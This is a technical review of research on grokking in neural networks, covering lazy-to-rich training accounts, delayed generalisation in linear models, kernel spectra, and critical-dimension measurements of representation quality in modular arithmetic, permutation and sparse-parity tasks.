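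Before the transition, the network classifies like a kernel machine, drawing the boundary that leaves the widest margin around the training examples given its initial features. After the transition, the weights satisfy the first-order conditions for the widest margin the whole network can achieve when its features can also change. These conditions are necessary for an optimum but don't guarantee one. For any small constant c, as α goes to infinity, the network at time (1 − c)(log α)/λ becomes equivalent to the kernel classifier, and it meets the margin conditions at some point before (1 + c)(log α)/λ. Hu, one of the paper's authors, uses 0.999 and 1.001 as the two multiples of (log α)/λ in the talk *Toward Demystifying Grokking*.

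The change is sharp only relative to the wait before it. With α = 100 and λ = 10⁻⁴, for example, (log α)/λ is about 46,000 units of time, and a window of 1% on either side lasts about 920. As α grows and λ shrinks, this window lengthens without bound while remaining 2% of the wait. The theorem doesn't describe what happens inside the window, where the features could change smoothly over many steps. Because it concerns a limit, it also doesn't give the window's width for any particular network.

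How sharply test accuracy rises also depends on weight decay. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the addition table mod 97. Training accuracy reached 100% within 10⁶ steps, and test accuracy jumped at around 10⁷. Larger initial weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump. Without weight decay, they had to keep raising the learning rate to see any progress as the loss fell. Test accuracy then rose slowly from about zero to 100% between 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, measured in equivalent training time.

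The regression network of Kumar and colleagues has no weight decay, and it isn't homogeneous because it mixes linear and quadratic terms. So the best proof of abruptness does not cover the example on which the lazy-to-rich account was built.

It also does not separate the encoder from the readout. In one of the paper's worked examples, the readout weights are the same as the first-layer weights, so the two always change together. The network has to learn, from 256 examples, a label that depends on 3 of 100,000 inputs. It first finds a solution that spreads weight over all the inputs and fails on new data, and later finds one that concentrates weight on a few inputs and succeeds on new data.

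The same theory implies that the late change can do harm when the early solution suits the task better. Lyu and colleagues constructed such a task with 32 training examples. Test accuracy reached 100% and then, much later, fell to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking". This result confirms the theory's prediction and shows that leaving the lazy regime does not necessarily produce a better representation.

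### Output scale as a control in transformers

The case for extending the lazy-to-rich account to transformers depends mainly on the experiments with α. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) argue in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* that α does not control laziness in transformers.

They trained a one-layer transformer with width 128 and four attention heads on 30% of the table for addition mod 113. Training ran for 10,000 epochs on the full training set, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Under plain gradient descent with squared error, multiplying the output by α makes the weight updates roughly α² times larger, and dividing the learning rate by α² cancels this. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which already removes most of α's effect on the size of the updates. Dividing the learning rate by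 α² as well makes the updates far too small when α is large and far too large when α is small. Standard implementations of AdamW also multiply the weight decay by the learning rate, so regularisation changes too.

When Singh and colleagues divided the learning rate by α², they reproduced the earlier trend, in which larger α gave a longer delay. When they held the learning rate at 0.001, the trend reversed and larger α gave faster generalisation. They attribute the reversal to α acting, at a fixed learning rate, as an inverse temperature in the softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities.

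If Kumar and colleagues applied the α² rule to their transformer, as Singh and colleagues think they did, the run with α = 0.15 had about 44 times the base learning rate. That alone could explain why its delay vanished. The same doubt applies to their experiment that set the effect of α against that of weight decay. The values in the last column of the table are calculated on the assumption that Kumar and colleagues used the rule.

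| Output scale α | Weight decay setting | Delay | Weight decay per step, relative to α = 1 and a setting of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Long | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | None | 20 |
| 1.4 | 5 | Returns | 2.6 |

The delay returned in the last row, and Kumar and colleagues took this as a sign that extra laziness had offset the extra weight decay. But the delay was absent only in the run with by far the most weight decay per step, so we don't need laziness to explain the pattern.

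This objection does not affect the regression results, because Kumar and colleagues obtained them with plain gradient descent and squared error, for which the rule is correct. But it removes much of the reason to think the same mechanism operates in the transformer.

Singh and colleagues also examined the representation directly. They computed the effective rank of the vectors that the last layer receives, using only the training pairs, to check whether the network was fitting those pairs lazily. The effective rank and the shape of the eigenvalue spectrum both changed continuously throughout training, and they conclude that the network learns features from the beginning. Effective rank ignores the overall size of the vectors, so weight decay shrinking them all equally can't alone explain the change. But a representation can change without improving, and some of the early change may be memorisation.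 The finding rules out a representation that stays fixed until onset, but not one that changes much faster around onset than before it.

They also added layer normalisation at different points in the transformer, with five runs for each arrangement. Normalising only the input to the feed-forward block, which is inside the encoder, shortened the delay most. For the unmodified network, they recomputed the training loss at every step with that input rescaled to a standard length. This loss was much higher than the ordinary training loss while the network was memorising, and it fell when the network generalised. At least some of the memorisation therefore relied on the size of signals within the encoder, which is hard to explain if only the readout was biased.

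### How long do the features stay fixed?

Measuring the kernel itself is more direct than experimenting with α. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how far the kernel moved from its initial state in a one-hidden-layer network learning modular addition. The kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically.

They also proved that a fixed kernel must do badly on this task. An untrained network receives the numbers as interchangeable symbols, so its kernel cannot favour the real addition table over one with the symbols scrambled. To do well on the real table, it would have to do well on all the scrambled ones too. When the task is to judge whether a + b = c for a given triple, any such kernel method needs at least a constant fraction of all p³ triples. With fewer, its expected error is at least half that of always answering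 zero. Networks that fit the training data with suitably small weights can generalise from around p² triples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof doesn't give the value of the constant fraction, so we can't use it to check whether 30% of a table is too little, but it does explain why so many architectures fail on modular addition at first.

How far the kernel has moved is a crude measure, since a kernel also moves when the weights simply grow. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* therefore distinguishes between leaving the lazy regime and the kernel acquiring content relevant to the task. Bautiste, Bachmann and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Learning Dynamics Under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, examined this content in a task where the label depends on whether a certain few of many binary inputs contain an odd number of ones. While the network was overfitting, the kernel's leading eigenfunctions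 were unrelated to those few inputs. They came to depend mainly on those inputs later, as the network began to generalise.

Of the kernel measurements, this one comes closest to showing a representation that reorganises at onset. However, the leading eigenfunctions are only those with the largest eigenvalues. A useful feature whose eigenvalue grows steadily will not be among them until it overtakes others, and will then seem to appear suddenly. The same caution applies to *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025), which recovers Fourier features from the top of the kernel's spectrum in modular arithmetic and proposes using the spectrum to detect the grokking transition.

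Kumar and colleagues' account requires the features to stay roughly fixed until the training loss is low. The strict reading requires them to stay fixed until onset, when test accuracy starts to rise, which can be much later. The kernel measurements of Mohamadi and colleagues support the first claim for their network but do not establish what happens between those two moments. Chou and colleagues present evidence against the second claim, and cite earlier work in which the kernel of image classifiers changed well before onset. They also point out that in Kumar and colleagues' regression runs, the alignment between kernel and labels rose steadily throughout training.

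Only Lyu and colleagues assert something like the strict reading, and only for an idealised limit. For ordinary networks, it is a hypothesis that critics have proposed for testing. The critics have reason to test it, because Kumar and colleagues suggest in their main text that lazy training produced the memorising solutions found in earlier work on grokking, including work on the transformer. In their appendix, however, they compare the transformer with its linear approximation and find that the two diverge early, even though the network goes on to grok. They attribute this to weight decay and describe the lazy-to-rich transition as "sufficient but not necessary" for delayed feature learning.

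## Linear models: delayed generalisation with no representation to learn

Kumar and colleagues' regression network grokked although its readout never trained. At the opposite extreme, a linear model f(x) = Wφ(x) has only a readout, W, to train, because φ(x) is the raw input or some other fixed function of it. The representation doesn't change during training, so any delay in generalisation must have another cause.

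### A student that copies a teacher

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai solved a model of this kind in *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023). Each input x is a list of d numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. A fixed "teacher" vector T gives the correct output, T · x. Gradient descent trains a randomly initialised "student" vector S to reproduce this output on N examples.

The training and test losses depend on S and T only through their difference, D = S − T. The test loss, which is the average squared error on new inputs, equals |D|², because new inputs vary equally in all directions. The training loss is DᵀΣD, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. A finite sample varies more in some directions than in others, so the training loss weights them unequally.

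Training shrinks the part of D along each eigenvector of Σ at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue ν. With learning rate η, and a test loss that starts at 1, the losses after t steps are approximately

training loss = average of ν e^(−4ηνt), test loss = average of e^(−4ηνt),

where the average runs over the eigenvalues. If the training inputs hardly vary in some direction, ν is small there. An error in that direction adds little to the training loss and shrinks slowly, but it counts in full towards the test loss. This is the only source of delay in the model.

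How small the eigenvalues get depends on r = d/N. When d and N are large, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is about (1 − √r)², which approaches zero as r approaches 1. For r below 1, both losses eventually fall at the same exponential rate, with the test loss larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √r)². Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε, and they define the delay as the time between training and test accuracy reaching 95%. For very small ε, the delay is

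ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²).

For larger ε, we can use their late-time expressions for the losses. With η = 0.01, ε = 0.001 and r = 0.9, training accuracy reaches 95% after about 2,400 steps and test accuracy after about 23,000. With r = 0.1, test accuracy reaches 95% only about 20 steps after training accuracy does.

If r is above 1, the training inputs don't vary in some directions. Training cannot correct errors in those directions, so the test loss levels off at 1 − 1/r. Weight decay removes the student's random starting weights there, but the data contain no information about the teacher's, so by the paper's formula about half of the remaining error stays. If r is below 1, weight decay isn't needed and leaves a small permanent error. This error is 1/(1 − r)² times as large on test inputs as on training inputs, or 100 times at r = 0.9, so with some thresholds test accuracy never reaches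 training accuracy.

### How a threshold makes smooth improvement look sudden

Levi and colleagues call grokking in this model "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". The student's error on a new input is Gaussian with mean zero and variance L, the test loss. Accuracy, the share of answers with a squared error below ε, is therefore erf(√(ε/(2L))), where erf is the error function.

| Test loss L | 10,000ε | 1,000ε | 100ε | 10ε | ε | 0.1ε |
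|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 0.8% | 2.5% | 8% | 25% | 68% | 99.8% |

Suppose L falls tenfold every 1,000 steps. Over the first 2,000 steps, accuracy rises from 0.8% to 8%, which would be hard to see on most plots. Over the next 3,000, it rises from 8% to 99.8%. L shrinks by the same proportion at every step throughout, and nothing special happens to the student when L falls below ε.

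The threshold alone doesn't produce a long flat stretch. Test accuracy rises from 5% to 95% as L falls from about 250ε to 0.26ε, a nearly thousandfold drop. In the example with r = 0.9, L starts at only 1,000ε, so accuracy begins to rise fairly soon. Larger starting weights can keep accuracy flat for longer. If the student's starting weights are 100 times larger, L starts about 5,000 times higher and has to fall by a factor of about 20,000 before accuracy reaches 5%.

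Accuracy defined this way can also mislead in the other direction. When Levi and colleagues gave the student many outputs, with starting weights scaled down to match, the average error per output started below ε, so accuracy was close to 100% almost from the start and the delay disappeared.

The word "artifact" fits the jump better than the delay. At r = 0.9, the late test loss is 380 times the training loss, and a plot of both would show this gap without any threshold.

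### Forgetting the starting weights

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that the loss itself can show a long delay. Their linear model has more weights (m) than training examples (n) and uses weight decay of strength λ. The examples span at most n directions, and gradient descent quickly corrects the weights in those directions. In the others, only weight decay changes the weights, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate. Until the random starting weights there have decayed, they spoil predictions on new inputs. The delay is proportional to 1/λ, so a small enough λ makes it arbitrarily long.

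In their standard experiment, m = 1,000, n = 100, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001. Their formulas imply that the training loss falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, while the test loss stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000.

But generalising is easy in this experiment. The teacher's weights have length 1 and each feature has variance 1/1,000, so a model that always predicted zero would have a test loss of 0.001, a tenth of the threshold. The student can get below the threshold by losing the influence of its starting weights, without learning much about the teacher. The theorem also covers harder targets, provided there are enough examples.

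Xu and colleagues saw the same delay in a two-layer ReLU network whose random hidden layer they kept fixed. Neither view predicts a late improvement with a fixed encoder. The result shows that a readout can overfit and later recover without any change in the encoder. So finding a readout that is biased before onset and less biased afterwards is not enough to show that a better encoder removed the bias, because weight decay could have removed it.

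Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, extends this analysis to gradient descent with momentum β, where the delay scales as (1 − β)/(ηλ). Kim finds the same scaling in modular addition, but the mechanism there may still differ, because *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* found similar scaling in networks whose kernel was adapting to the task.

Some linear examples also need a contrived starting point. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) trained a linear model on two examples with one useful input and three misleading ones. To get a clear delay, they set the starting weight to 0.0005 on the useful input and 0.9 on each of the others. The delay did not appear without weight decay.

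### When the highest score wins

In the networks that Chou and colleagues study, as in most work on grokking, the predicted class is the one with the highest score, so there is no ε to choose. With many classes, part of the threshold effect remains. Suppose there are 113 classes, the correct class's score is on average m higher than the others, and every score has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Accuracy is then about 1% at m = 0, 30% at m = 2 and 90% at m = 4, so a steady increase in m produces an S-shaped accuracy curve.

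In Levi and colleagues' model, the loss L determines accuracy. This direct link does not carry over to classification, where doubling every score changes the loss but leaves every prediction the same. Accuracy there depends on how large the useful part of the score is relative to the rest.

Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, studied delayed generalisation in logistic regression, the standard linear method for classification. The two classes in their data differ along one axis and have random noise along d others. Test accuracy depends only on the ratio of the weight on the useful axis to the overall size of the weights on the noise axes.

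When d/N is above ½, the noise alone can almost certainly separate the training examples, and the model never generalises perfectly. Below ½, it eventually generalises perfectly. Just below ½, the noise weights grow very large before they level off. If the noise is also strong, they reach that size quickly, and the useful weight, which grows only logarithmically, can take arbitrarily long to overtake them. The test loss meanwhile rises before it falls. Test accuracy climbed from the start under plain gradient descent, but Beck and colleagues got the familiar plateau, at 50%, by using the Adam optimiser with d/N = 0.495.

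So generalisation in classification can be delayed without an error threshold or a change of features. Weight decay isn't needed either. Gning and Dohmatob (2026) also proved this in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, for a model with one weak but perfectly reliable input and many noise inputs. Of these models, theirs comes closest to learning a feature, because they made the weight on the reliable input a product of two trained numbers, so it grows slowly from a small start.

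With 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, their formulas give a test accuracy of only 63% when the useful weight is halfway to its final value. Accuracy reaches 95% only once the weight is at 83% of that value. Much of the useful learning can therefore happen before it shows in test accuracy, as the progress measures for modular addition also suggest.

A model that changes smoothly can still reach perfect accuracy at a definite moment. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2022) gives a one-dimensional example in which a gap separates the two classes. The decision boundary approaches its final position exponentially, and the test error becomes exactly zero when the boundary enters the gap.

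### A boundary that drifts away and returns

In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) describe a delay caused by the constant term b in a linear classifier w · x + b. They use plain gradient descent on an exponential loss, without weight decay. A gap of fixed width separates the classes, and the boundary with the widest margin passes through the origin, so the ideal b is zero.

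Early on, all the training examples influence b, and it stays near zero if the classes are of equal size. Later the support vectors, the examples closest to the ideal boundary, dominate. If one class has more of them, they pull b away from zero, towards a limit of roughly half the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' support vector counts. The boundary's distance from the origin is |b|/|w|, so as |w| grows like log t, the boundary eventually returns to the origin, though very slowly.

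For four ratios of support vectors, this predicts limits of 0.144, 0.092, 0.049 and 0. Vedantam and colleagues measured about 0.14, 0.085, 0.045 and 0 in two-dimensional experiments with 1,000 points per class. When the classes had unequal numbers of support vectors, accuracy on test points very close to the boundary fell to 50% and recovered only after a million epochs, whereas there was no delay when the numbers were equal.

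The paper's main theorem gives a lower bound on the time to generalise on such points. Up to constants, the bound is exponential in |b∞| − RB, where b∞ is the limit of b, R bounds the length of the inputs and B bounds the part of w that doesn't grow. The bound is very weak because, by the paper's definitions, |b∞| can exceed RB by at most half the logarithm of the support-vector ratio. The guaranteed time is therefore at most the square root of that ratio, or about 1.2 steps for a ratio of 4 to 3, so the evidence for long delays comes from the experiments.

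Even there, the delay depends on the choice of test points. On points drawn from the same distribution as the training data, accuracy was close to 100% within about 100 epochs, because the misplaced boundary affected only a thin strip. Vedantam and colleagues also trained a deep network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s. Its output bias moved as predicted, but test accuracy stayed near 100%. They acknowledge that they "do not observe grokking in its usual form". Their model is a poor example of grokking, although it illustrates slow correction of a readout well.

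### Why modular addition needs more than a readout

A delayed jump in test accuracy doesn't require a change of representation, since it also occurs in linear models, which learn no representation. Such a change may still happen in networks with hidden layers, and a linear model on the raw symbols provably fails at modular addition.

Such a model would give each possible answer c a score of the form u_c(a) + v_c(b), with one number for each input symbol. For two different answers c and c′, consider the score of c minus the score of c′, summed over the p pairs whose correct answer is c. The same sum over the p pairs whose correct answer is c′ has the same total, because each value of a and each value of b occurs exactly once in both sets of pairs. To get every pair right, the model would need the first total to be positive and the second to be negative, which is impossible if they are equal.

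Random hidden features would remove this obstacle, but Mohamadi and colleagues' result on fixed kernels suggests that a model relying on them would need far more of the table. An error threshold also cannot explain the behaviour of the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, because its test loss, which involves no threshold, dropped suddenly too. The representation in these networks almost certainly has to improve at some point, and only measurements during training can show how much of the improvement comes before test accuracy rises.

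## Representation quality in six task and network pairs

Chou and colleagues trained two kinds of network on each of three tasks and tracked critical dimension, which is low when the classes are easy to tell apart in the representation. In all six cases, a sizeable part of the fall in critical dimension came before test accuracy began to rise.

### Six networks and four phases

The three tasks are modular addition, composition of permutations and sparse parity. For addition, the modulus p is 113 and the data include only pairs in which a is larger than b. This leaves 6,328 pairs and ensures that a network trained on 5 + 3 is never tested on 3 + 5. For permutations, each input names two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects (the group S5), and the answer is the result of applying one after the other. For sparse parity, each input is a row of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is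 the product of the numbers in three positions that the network has to identify.

Chou and colleagues trained an MLP and a one-block transformer on each task.

| Task | Network | Training examples | Average per class | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition mod 113 | MLP | 3,164 | 28 | 2,000 |
| Addition mod 113 | Transformer | 3,797 | 34 | 500 |
| Permutations | MLP | 6,000 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Permutations | Transformer | 5,760 | 48 | 400 |
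| Sparse parity | MLP | 1,200 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Sparse parity | Transformer | 1,000 | 500 | 3,000 |

They ran each pair from three random starting points and analysed about 200 checkpoints per run, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. They divided each run into four phases. Memorisation lasts until training accuracy reaches 99% and stays there for three checkpoints. Post-memorisation lasts from then until onset, the transition runs from onset to offset, and everything later is post-grokking. Before locating onset, they smoothed the test curve over five checkpoints, which if anything dates onset slightly too early and so makes the share of improvement before onset look smaller than it is.

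In the permutation MLP, the paper's main worked example, the readout is the transpose of the embedding matrix, so the encoder and the readout share parameters. This is not a problem for critical dimension, which depends only on the representation. But it is an odd choice for a study of how fast the encoder and the readout learn relative to each other, because every update to W also changes the encoder.

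Each pair also has a counterpart that doesn't grok. Chou and colleagues obtained these by some combination of smaller initial readout weights, a different learning rate and more training data. (The appendix is inconsistent about whether large initial readout weights cause rich or lazy training. The usual theory is that they cause lazy training.) The counterparts are mainly relevant to the alignment gap, which is the study's evidence about the readout.

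### From random projections to a quadratic programme

To define critical dimension, take the representations of some examples from two classes and project them onto n randomly chosen directions. Let p(n) be the probability that a hyperplane still separates the two classes after the projection, averaged over pairs of classes. If the representation has N dimensions,

N_crit = Σ (1 − p(n)), summed over n from 1 to N.

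p(n) usually rises from near 0 to near 1 over a fairly narrow range of n. When it does, N_crit is close to the n at which p(n) passes one half.

Estimating p(n) by brute force is slow, so Chou and colleagues used an equivalent formula:

N_crit = average of min |v − t|²,

where t is a random vector with N independent standard normal entries. The minimum is over every vector v that satisfies v · z ≥ 0 for each representation z in one class and v · z ≤ 0 for each z in the other. In other words, pick a direction at random and measure how far one has to move it before it separates the classes. If many directions separate them, a random one is usually close to a solution, and the average is small. Each minimisation is a quadratic programme, meaning that it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly. Chou and colleagues used 200 random vectors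 and 30 examples per class, and averaged over 50 repeats.

If the encoder scatters two classes of 30 examples without regard to class, their critical dimension is about 30, because by a theorem of Cover, 60 points with random labels have an even chance of being separable in 30 dimensions. At the other extreme, if each class collapses to a single point, manifold capacity (the number of classes divided by the critical dimension, N_crit) reaches its maximum of 2, according to *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*. For two classes, this means a critical dimension of 1.

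Critical dimension depends on the classes, unlike the effective rank that Singh and colleagues measured. Squashing randomly scattered points towards a few directions lowers their effective rank, but their critical dimension stays at about 30, provided they still span enough dimensions. This is because an invertible linear map can't make inseparable points separable.

### Average-case separability

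The best possible classifier can do equally well on two representations with very different critical dimensions. Chou and colleagues illustrate this with two Gaussian classes in a plane. Suppose the classes are centred at −2 and +2 on the horizontal axis, with a standard deviation of 1 in that direction. Both have standard deviation s in the vertical direction, which carries no information about class. The best classifier is the vertical line halfway between them, which classifies 98% of points correctly whatever the value of s.

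Now project the points onto a line at an angle θ to the horizontal. The best accuracy on that line is

Φ(2|cos θ| / √(cos²θ + s² sin²θ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Vertical spread s | Accuracy at 0° | Accuracy at 45° | Accuracy at 80° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| 1 | 98% | 92% | 64% |
| 10 | 98% | 58% | 51% |

Almost any direction works when the vertical spread s is small, but only directions very close to the horizontal work when it is large. The critical dimension rises with s, although the best classifier never gets worse.

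This average-case measure suits the dispute over grokking because a readout learns from limited training data and may not find the one good direction. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* similarly describes manifold capacity as a measure of how suitable a representation is for learning to classify, rather than how well an optimal decoder would perform.

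But the example also shows that critical dimension can fall without the encoder learning anything new about the classes, since shrinking s from 10 to 0.1 is enough to lower it. In a network trained with weight decay, some of the fall could therefore come from removing leftover noise after the useful features are in place, as in Nanda and colleagues' cleanup phase.

The main evidence that critical dimension tracks feature learning comes from Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*. They trained two-layer networks at five settings from lazy to rich, and manifold capacity ranked all five correctly. Test accuracy hardly distinguished them, and the size of the weight changes and the alignment between kernel and labels sometimes misranked them. They also proved that capacity after one gradient step increases with the learning rate, and that accuracy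 increases with capacity. The proof requires Gaussian inputs and a fixed random readout, in the limit where width, input dimension and number of examples grow together. It doesn't extend to thousands of steps of training on modular addition, so the case for using the measure there is mostly empirical.

### How much of the fall comes before onset

In the permutation MLP, critical dimension fell gradually through all four phases. Across the six pairs, roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall in critical dimension on training examples came before onset, compared with about 5% to 50% on test examples.

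These figures count against the strict reading, under which the representation should stay near its initial quality until onset, because they show at least some useful change before then. Even 5% is probably more than sampling error. With 200 random vectors and 50 repeats, that error should be roughly 0.1 for a critical dimension near 30, while 5% of a fall from 30 to single figures is more than 1.

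The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because the larger falls in critical dimension were measured on the training examples. An encoder can lower critical dimension on those examples by memorising them, since pulling together examples with the same label makes them easier to fit. It would presumably do so even if the labels were random. Critical dimension could therefore fall by 80% on training examples even if the encoder had learned little of general use.

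The test examples are the better guide, and they are less favourable to Chou and colleagues. Between 50% and 95% of the fall in critical dimension on these examples came at or after onset. At 95%, a graph of critical dimension would look much like the one the strict reading predicts.

Critical dimension measured on test examples shows how easily some hyperplane could separate the test examples of two classes, but not whether a readout fitted to the training examples would separate them. For example, an encoder could place the training examples of a class in one region and its test examples in another, and critical dimension would be low for both sets. Only a classifier fitted to one set and tested on the other, such as a linear probe, can rule this out.

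Kumar and colleagues' account requires features to stay fixed only during memorisation, but the percentages before onset also cover the time between memorisation and onset. If most of the early fall came after the network had fitted its training set, that would support their account. Testing it requires the share of the fall that occurs during memorisation, measured on test examples.

Even as totals, the percentages depend on when training stops. Truong found that embeddings keep compressing long after test accuracy is high. If critical dimension also keeps falling, a longer run has a larger total fall, so the share before onset is smaller even if the early phases are identical.

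The sparse-parity transformer, one of the six pairs, contributes very little because it grokked clearly from only one of its three starting points. The other two runs have no clear onset, so averages of "before" and "after" over all three mean little. The evidence comes mainly from the other five pairs and the one clear sparse-parity run.

### Small classes and averages over pairs

In modular addition, the classes are smaller than the method requires. Each answer c has 113 ordered pairs (a, b). Requiring a > b excludes the one pair with a = b and half of the rest, leaving 56. The MLP trains on half of the data, so an average class has 28 training and 28 test examples, fewer than the 30 that the method is supposed to sample. The transformer trains on 60%, so an average class has about 34 training and 22 test examples.

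If the sampling takes every available example, the transformer's test classes have 22 points each and its training classes have 30. If it draws 30 per class with replacement, duplicates leave about 17 distinct points in each test class and 20 in each training class. Either way, the test classes have fewer distinct points, which are easier to separate, so critical dimension will be lower on test examples than on training examples for a reason unrelated to learning.

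This makes direct comparisons between the two sets unreliable in modular addition. It affects the percentages less, because they compare a set with itself at different times, and its number of examples stays the same. The permutation task avoids the problem because it has at least 48 training and 70 test examples per class.

Averaging over pairs of classes could also make the fall look smoother than it is. Modular addition has 6,328 pairs of answers, and if each pair became separable suddenly but at a different time, the average would still decline gradually. This could plausibly happen because each frequency in the final circuit distinguishes some answers better than others. If the frequencies strengthened one after another, groups of answers would become separable at different times.

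Chou and colleagues calculated critical dimension separately for every pair of answers at four epochs. The values were roughly uniform early in training and formed visible patterns later. Four snapshots are too few to show how fast individual pairs changed, and the paper doesn't interpret the patterns.

They also tested whether the representation was useful for a related task by freezing encoders trained on a + b and fitting a probe to predict a − b. Late in training, the networks that had grokked did better than their counterparts that hadn't. So the finished encoders had learned something reusable, but this comparison doesn't show when.

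### Radius, dimension and alignment

The solutions to the quadratic programmes also show what makes the classes easier to separate. In each solution, a few examples stop v from moving any closer to t, much like the support vectors of an ordinary classifier. A weighted average of these examples gives one anchor point per class. The anchor points change with t. Their average is the centre of the class, and their scatter shows how the class varies around it. Chou and colleagues derive four quantities from them:

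- Radius is the size of the variation relative to the centre's distance from the origin.
- Dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the class varies.
- Centre alignment is the average absolute cosine between the centres of different classes.
- Axis alignment is the same average for the variations around the centres.

For radius R and dimension D, Chou, Le and colleagues give the approximation

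capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D,

which for two classes makes critical dimension about 2D/(1 + 1/R²). With D = 10 and R = 1, this is 10. Halving the dimension brings it down to 5, and halving the radius brings it down to 4.

Radius and dimension fell in both the MLPs and the transformers on all three tasks. Centre alignment rose and axis alignment fell in the MLPs, while the reverse happened in the transformers.

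The 2026 paper is inconsistent about what this means. It first states that higher axis alignment makes classes easier to separate, then counts the fall in the MLPs' axis alignment as an improvement, and its appendix also treats higher axis alignment as harmful. Earlier work by the same group settles the sign. Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022), in *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, analysed spherical classes of radius r whose centres lie at a typical distance r₀ from the origin. When the classifier needs no margin, and the number of dimensions in which each sphere extends is fixed, capacity depends only on the ratio

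r√(1 − λ) / (r₀√(1 − ψ)),

where λ is the correlation between the axes of different classes and ψ the correlation between their centres. A smaller ratio means a higher capacity. An axis correlation of 0.75 has the same effect as halving every radius, and a centre correlation of 0.75 has the same effect as halving every centre's distance from the origin. Aligned axes therefore help and aligned centres hurt. Chou, Le and colleagues found the same in simulated Gaussian classes.

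With the sign corrected, both changes in alignment help the transformers and work against the MLPs, a simpler contrast than the paper suggests. The MLPs' lower critical dimension must come from smaller radius and dimension, which more than made up for the changes in alignment.

These results don't show that attention causes this difference, because the networks also differ in other ways. The transformers for addition and permutations, unlike the MLPs, normalise the representation before the readout. On sparse parity, neither network normalises, but the MLP was trained with a different optimiser and loss function. The difference is unlikely to be an accident, since it appears on all three tasks, but its cause is still unclear.

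### From shares to rates

Chou and colleagues conclude that the improvement is "gradual and persistent rather than sudden". The shares support the weaker claim that some of the improvement occurs before onset. Because the phases differ in length, showing that it isn't sudden requires measuring the rate of improvement.

Suppose that onset comes at epoch 1,000 and offset at epoch 1,200. Of the total fall in critical dimension, 40% comes before onset, 40% between onset and offset, and 20% later. The fall is then five times as fast per epoch during the transition as before it, and 38 times as fast on a logarithmic time scale, even though the shares look gradual. Someone arguing for a late reorganisation could therefore accept every percentage in the study and still point to a sharp acceleration at onset.

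The saved checkpoints should be enough to test this. In a run of 2,000 epochs, 200 logarithmically spaced checkpoints are about 4% apart, so the transition in this example would contain around five. One could calculate the slope of critical dimension in each phase, separately for each run and on test examples, and check whether the slope jumps at onset. The curve for the permutation MLP reportedly falls without a break, which counts against an extreme jump, although a continuous curve can still steepen a great deal.

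Chou and colleagues also smoothed the training and test curves of each measure and correlated their changes from one checkpoint to the next. Over whole runs, the correlation for critical dimension was close to 1 in most cases, but it dropped around onset. So the representations of training and test examples changed together less closely at about the time the network began to generalise. This hints that onset differs from the rest of training, but the correlation ignores the size of the changes, so it can't show whether either curve speeds up.

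Effective dimension, a different measure, shows how early change and a late collapse can occur together. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, tracked it in MLPs with several hidden layers. It is defined as (Σμᵢ)²/Σμᵢ², where μᵢ are the variances of the representation along its principal axes, and it is high when the variance is spread over many directions. On addition mod 97, Kazanskii describes it as staying high for most of training and then collapsing sharply near the transition, most of all in the deepest hidden layer. The unsmoothed curves show a small number of abrupt drops.

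Yet in the same layer, effective dimension first fell below half of its initial value after about 15,000 to 25,000 steps, while the networks grokked only after 250,000 to 500,000. Both descriptions can be true only if effective dimension recovered after the early fall or fell steeply again much later. In either case, a table of shares or a single threshold would place much of the change long before the onset of grokking and would not show the collapse that accompanies onset.

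Effective dimension ignores class labels, so the collapse Kazanskii found may not appear in critical dimension. These networks also grokked under different conditions, since they trained on 30% of the table and had more layers. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a change that starts early continues at a steady rate.

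## The alignment gap between training and test data

Critical dimension describes only the encoder, so the claim that the readout starts out biased rests on a second measurement, the alignment gap. This compares how well the representation groups inputs by class on the training data and on the test data. In the permutation MLP, Chou and colleagues found a large positive gap before onset. It peaked at about the time training accuracy reached its maximum and fell towards zero as the network generalised. Across the six pairs of task and network, the average gap was typically largest in the period between full training accuracy and onset.

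### From similarity to speed of learning

The full neural tangent kernel has two terms, and the last-layer NTK keeps only the one for the readout's parameters, φ(x) · φ(x′). For n inputs, these dot products form an n × n matrix K = ΦᵀΦ, where each column of Φ is the representation of one input. The label matrix Y has one row per class and one column per input, with a 1 where the input belongs to the class and a 0 elsewhere. YᵀY is then an n × n matrix with a 1 wherever two inputs share a class.

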